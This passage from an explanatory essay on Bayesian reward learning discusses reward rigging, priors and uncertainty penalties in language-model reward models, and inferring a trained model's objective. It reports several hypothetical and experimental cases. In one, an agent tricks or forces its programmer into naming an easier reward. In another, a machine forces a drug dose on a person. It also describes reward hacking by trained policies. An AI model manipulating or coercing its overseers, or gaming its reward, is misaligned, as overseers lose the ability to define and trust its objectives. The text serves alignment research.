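A proper model of the person takes the robot's interference into account. If the robot blocks the way round, Alice goes through the vase whatever her weight is, so the probability stays at 0.10. If the robot doesn't interfere, the probability becomes 0.29 if she goes round and 0.003 if she goes through. She goes round with probability 0.34 and through with probability 0.66, so the average is again 0.10. A consistent Bayesian robot can therefore choose how much it learns, but it can't expect any action to move its belief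 in a particular direction.

Rohin Shah argued to Armstrong that if there is a fixed true reward and an agent plans optimally from a fixed prior over it, the agent can't be rigging its learning relative to that prior. Their exchange led to the post *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. Armstrong agrees when the prior covers facts the agent can't influence, but warns that many systems only appear to meet this condition. For example, an agent could start with a 50–50 prior over "cake" and "death" and update on whatever the programmer says. This seems Bayesian, but if death is easier to produce, the agent gains by tricking or forcing the programmer into saying "death". The update rule allows this because it treats the programmer's words as settling the reward, when they are only evidence about it.

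Even a correct update can lead to something that looks like rigging. Suppose a person would refuse heroin if asked now, but would ask for more after being given some. A machine that assumes people know their own reward has to find a reward function that fits both facts. One such function gives heroin a high value once the person has had it, so the machine may conclude that it should force the first dose on them. The fault is in its model of the person, which treats the effect of a drug as an expression of what they want. Banning the machine from changing anyone's tastes wouldn't be a good solution, because we would want it to be able to persuade someone to try strawberries.

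Shah replied that these are real unsolved problems with priors and update rules, but not rigging. That distinction seems right. A proper prior stops a machine from gaining by steering its own beliefs. It doesn't guarantee that those beliefs are about what the person really wants, and it doesn't help if the true reward was never among the candidates.

### Priors inside reward models

The reward models used to train language models raise the same problems on a larger scale. Each is a neural network that usually produces a single score for each answer, with no measure of uncertainty.

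The simplest way to add a prior is to put a squared penalty on the network's weights. Training then finds the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior. Developers often keep a pretrained network fixed and train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. If the adapter's weights are all zero, the network is unchanged, so a Gaussian prior centred on zero favours staying close to the pretrained network.

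A MAP estimate still has no spread. The *Laplace approximation* adds one by fitting a Gaussian at the posterior's peak, with a variance equal to the inverse of the peak's curvature. For Alice's vase weight, the peak was at −0.40 after one choice to spare the vase, given a prior centred on zero with σ = 1. The prior contributes 1 to the curvature there and her choice contributes 0.24, so the variance is 1/1.24, about 0.81, and the standard deviation is 0.90. After ten such choices, the peak is at −1.63 and the standard deviation is 0.65. For a weight that the data give no information about, the curvature comes from the prior alone and the standard deviation stays at 1.

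Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied this to the adapter of a trained reward model, which gave every answer a score and a variance. They then used the model for best-of-n selection. Selecting by the average score would have ignored the new variances, for the reason that the three robots all took the shortcut. They therefore subtracted a penalty:

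adjusted score = score − k × (standard deviation or variance)

With k = 1 and the standard deviation as the penalty, an answer that scores 7 with a standard deviation of 3 drops to 4. It then ranks below an answer that scores 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which drops to 4.5.

As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, stood in for the true reward. It labelled pairs of answers to train a 70-million-parameter reward model. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model then wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. When the small reward model chose the best of n answers by its ordinary score, the true reward first rose and then fell as n grew. The penalty reduced this fall considerably. Averaging several reward models also helped, and combining it with the penalty helped more.

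In one of their examples, a language model trained by reinforcement learning without such a penalty was asked for a company that gives back to the community. It produced a long string of phrases about ensuring integrity and quality, which the small reward model scored at 7.1 and the large one at −0.9. Variance can reveal this kind of error because the answer is unlike anything in the training data. It is much less likely to reveal a mistake that the people comparing answers all made, since the reward model has plenty of consistent data on it.

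### Priors on preferences

A prior can also apply to preferences directly. Suppose one answer has beaten an average answer in 3 comparisons out of 3, and another in 30 out of 30. The reward that best fits either record is infinite, because any finite reward leaves some chance of losing. A *Beta prior* fixes this by adding imaginary votes to each record, such as one win and one loss. The estimated chances of winning are then 4/5 and 31/32. If the reward is the logarithm of the odds, the two answers get 1.4 and 3.4, so the answer with more evidence behind it has the higher reward.

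*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns from the comparison data how many imaginary votes to give each trajectory, with more going to trajectories that people had compared often. The method learns a distribution over rewards and trains a policy to maximise its average return in the worst 10% of cases. The researchers tested it on simulated robots, an "ant" and a "swimmer", whose route to a goal crosses an area where movement is unpredictable. All rewards are negative, so numbers closer to zero are better.

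| Method | Ant: average reward | Ant: worst 10% | Ant: steps in risky area | Swimmer: average reward | Swimmer: worst 10% | Swimmer: steps in risky area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference learning | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58 | −2,822 | −4,513 | 333 |
| Uniform prior, cautious policy | −2,061 | −2,577 | 44 | −2,711 | −3,856 | 252 |
| Learned prior, policy maximises the average | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53 | −2,575 | −4,070 | 231 |
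| Learned prior, cautious policy | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 | −2,913 | −3,498 | 114 |

The last two rows use the same kind of prior but different planning rules. Cautious planning raised scores in the worst cases by 420 points for the ant and 572 for the swimmer, but lowered average scores by 128 and 338 points. The learned prior also scored higher than the uniform one in the worst cases. However, these tests favour the method because the researchers built the data so that risky routes had fewer comparisons. In ordinary data, a rarely compared trajectory may be safe, but a cautious policy will still avoid it.

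Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, with 1.1 and 8 billion parameters, on comparisons of helpful and harmful answers. On 280 test prompts covering 14 kinds of harm, their method reduced harmful output compared with ordinary training, as judged by a language model. They attribute the reduction to the rarity of harmful sentences in the data, which makes the reward for those sentences uncertain.

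Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a reward model that reads a few example comparisons before judging a new pair. For each pair it outputs a Beta distribution over the probability that the first answer is better. The training loss rewards it for favouring the answer that people preferred and penalises it, with a weight λ, for moving away from a uniform prior. The best possible output for a preferred answer has a simple formula:

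mean probability = (1 + 1/λ) / (2 + 1/λ)

This amounts to one imaginary vote each way plus 1/λ votes for the preferred answer. If λ is 0.1, the model's ideal confidence is 11/12, or 0.92. In their main method, λ is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so with 16 examples the ideal confidence rises to 0.994. They describe this as a theoretical guarantee against overoptimisation, which seems too strong, because the formula only limits how confident the model should be about its training pairs. The model can still wrongly prefer answers far from those pairs, and a policy can find them.

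The experiments give better reasons to use the prior. Hong, Tang and Wang reversed the labels on a share of the examples and checked whether the model's judgments reversed in the same proportion. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.25 without a penalty pulling the model towards the prior, 0.14 with a constant penalty and 0.10 with one that weakens as examples accumulate. A standard model trained on the same examples had an error of 0.26, about the same as without the penalty, so the benefit comes from the penalty and not merely from outputting a Beta distribution.

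On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, the model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary reward model gets 70.2% without any examples, so the advantage is the ability to adapt more than the accuracy. The model also adapted to examples that favoured harmful or dishonest answers, following them up to 89% of the time.

They also used reward models to train a small language model to solve mathematics problems. It scored 53.8% on MATH500 with their method, 51.4% with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% with a program that checks the final answer. When λ, which sets the strength of the prior, was 0.5 instead of 0.1, their method scored 50.2%. The gain over the ordinary reward model is about 12 problems out of 500 and disappears at the higher λ, so it is weak evidence that the prior improves training.

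### Inferring what a language model is optimising

The demonstrator in Bayesian reward learning can also be a machine. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) try to infer the objective that a language model acquired in training. They trained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then gave the trained and untrained versions the same prompts and treated the trained version's output as the preferred one in each pair.

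Their inferred reward is linear in features that the language model computes from text, with a Gaussian prior centred on zero. They split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each as the prior for the next. For the largest model, the posterior narrowed with each round and its predictions became more accurate.

They tested the inferred reward by training the original, untrained model on it. With the posterior mean from the first round, the model learned to hack the reward, avoiding toxic words by repeating itself, drifting off topic and breaking off mid-sentence. With the means from rounds two to five, its output was fluent and about as free of toxicity as if they had trained it on the true classifier. They trained on the mean each time, so the width of the posterior couldn't affect training directly. The later rounds worked better because more data had improved the mean.

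The variance of the inferred reward is more useful as a warning. It rose with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989, so an auditor could use it to flag texts on which the inferred objective is unreliable. Part of the correlation is built in, though, because in a linear model with uncertain weights the variance of the score grows with the size of the features, whether or not the model is right.

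A narrowing posterior is also weak evidence that the audit has found the true objective. Under the comparison formula, more comparisons generally narrow the posterior even if no linear reward describes what the model is doing, just as 50 spared vases made the robot sure of −5. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards on fixed features are restrictive and suggest richer families of reward functions. They could check their result against the true reward because they had chosen it themselves. An auditor who doesn't know the model's objective can't do that, and would have to look for behaviour that no candidate reward explains.
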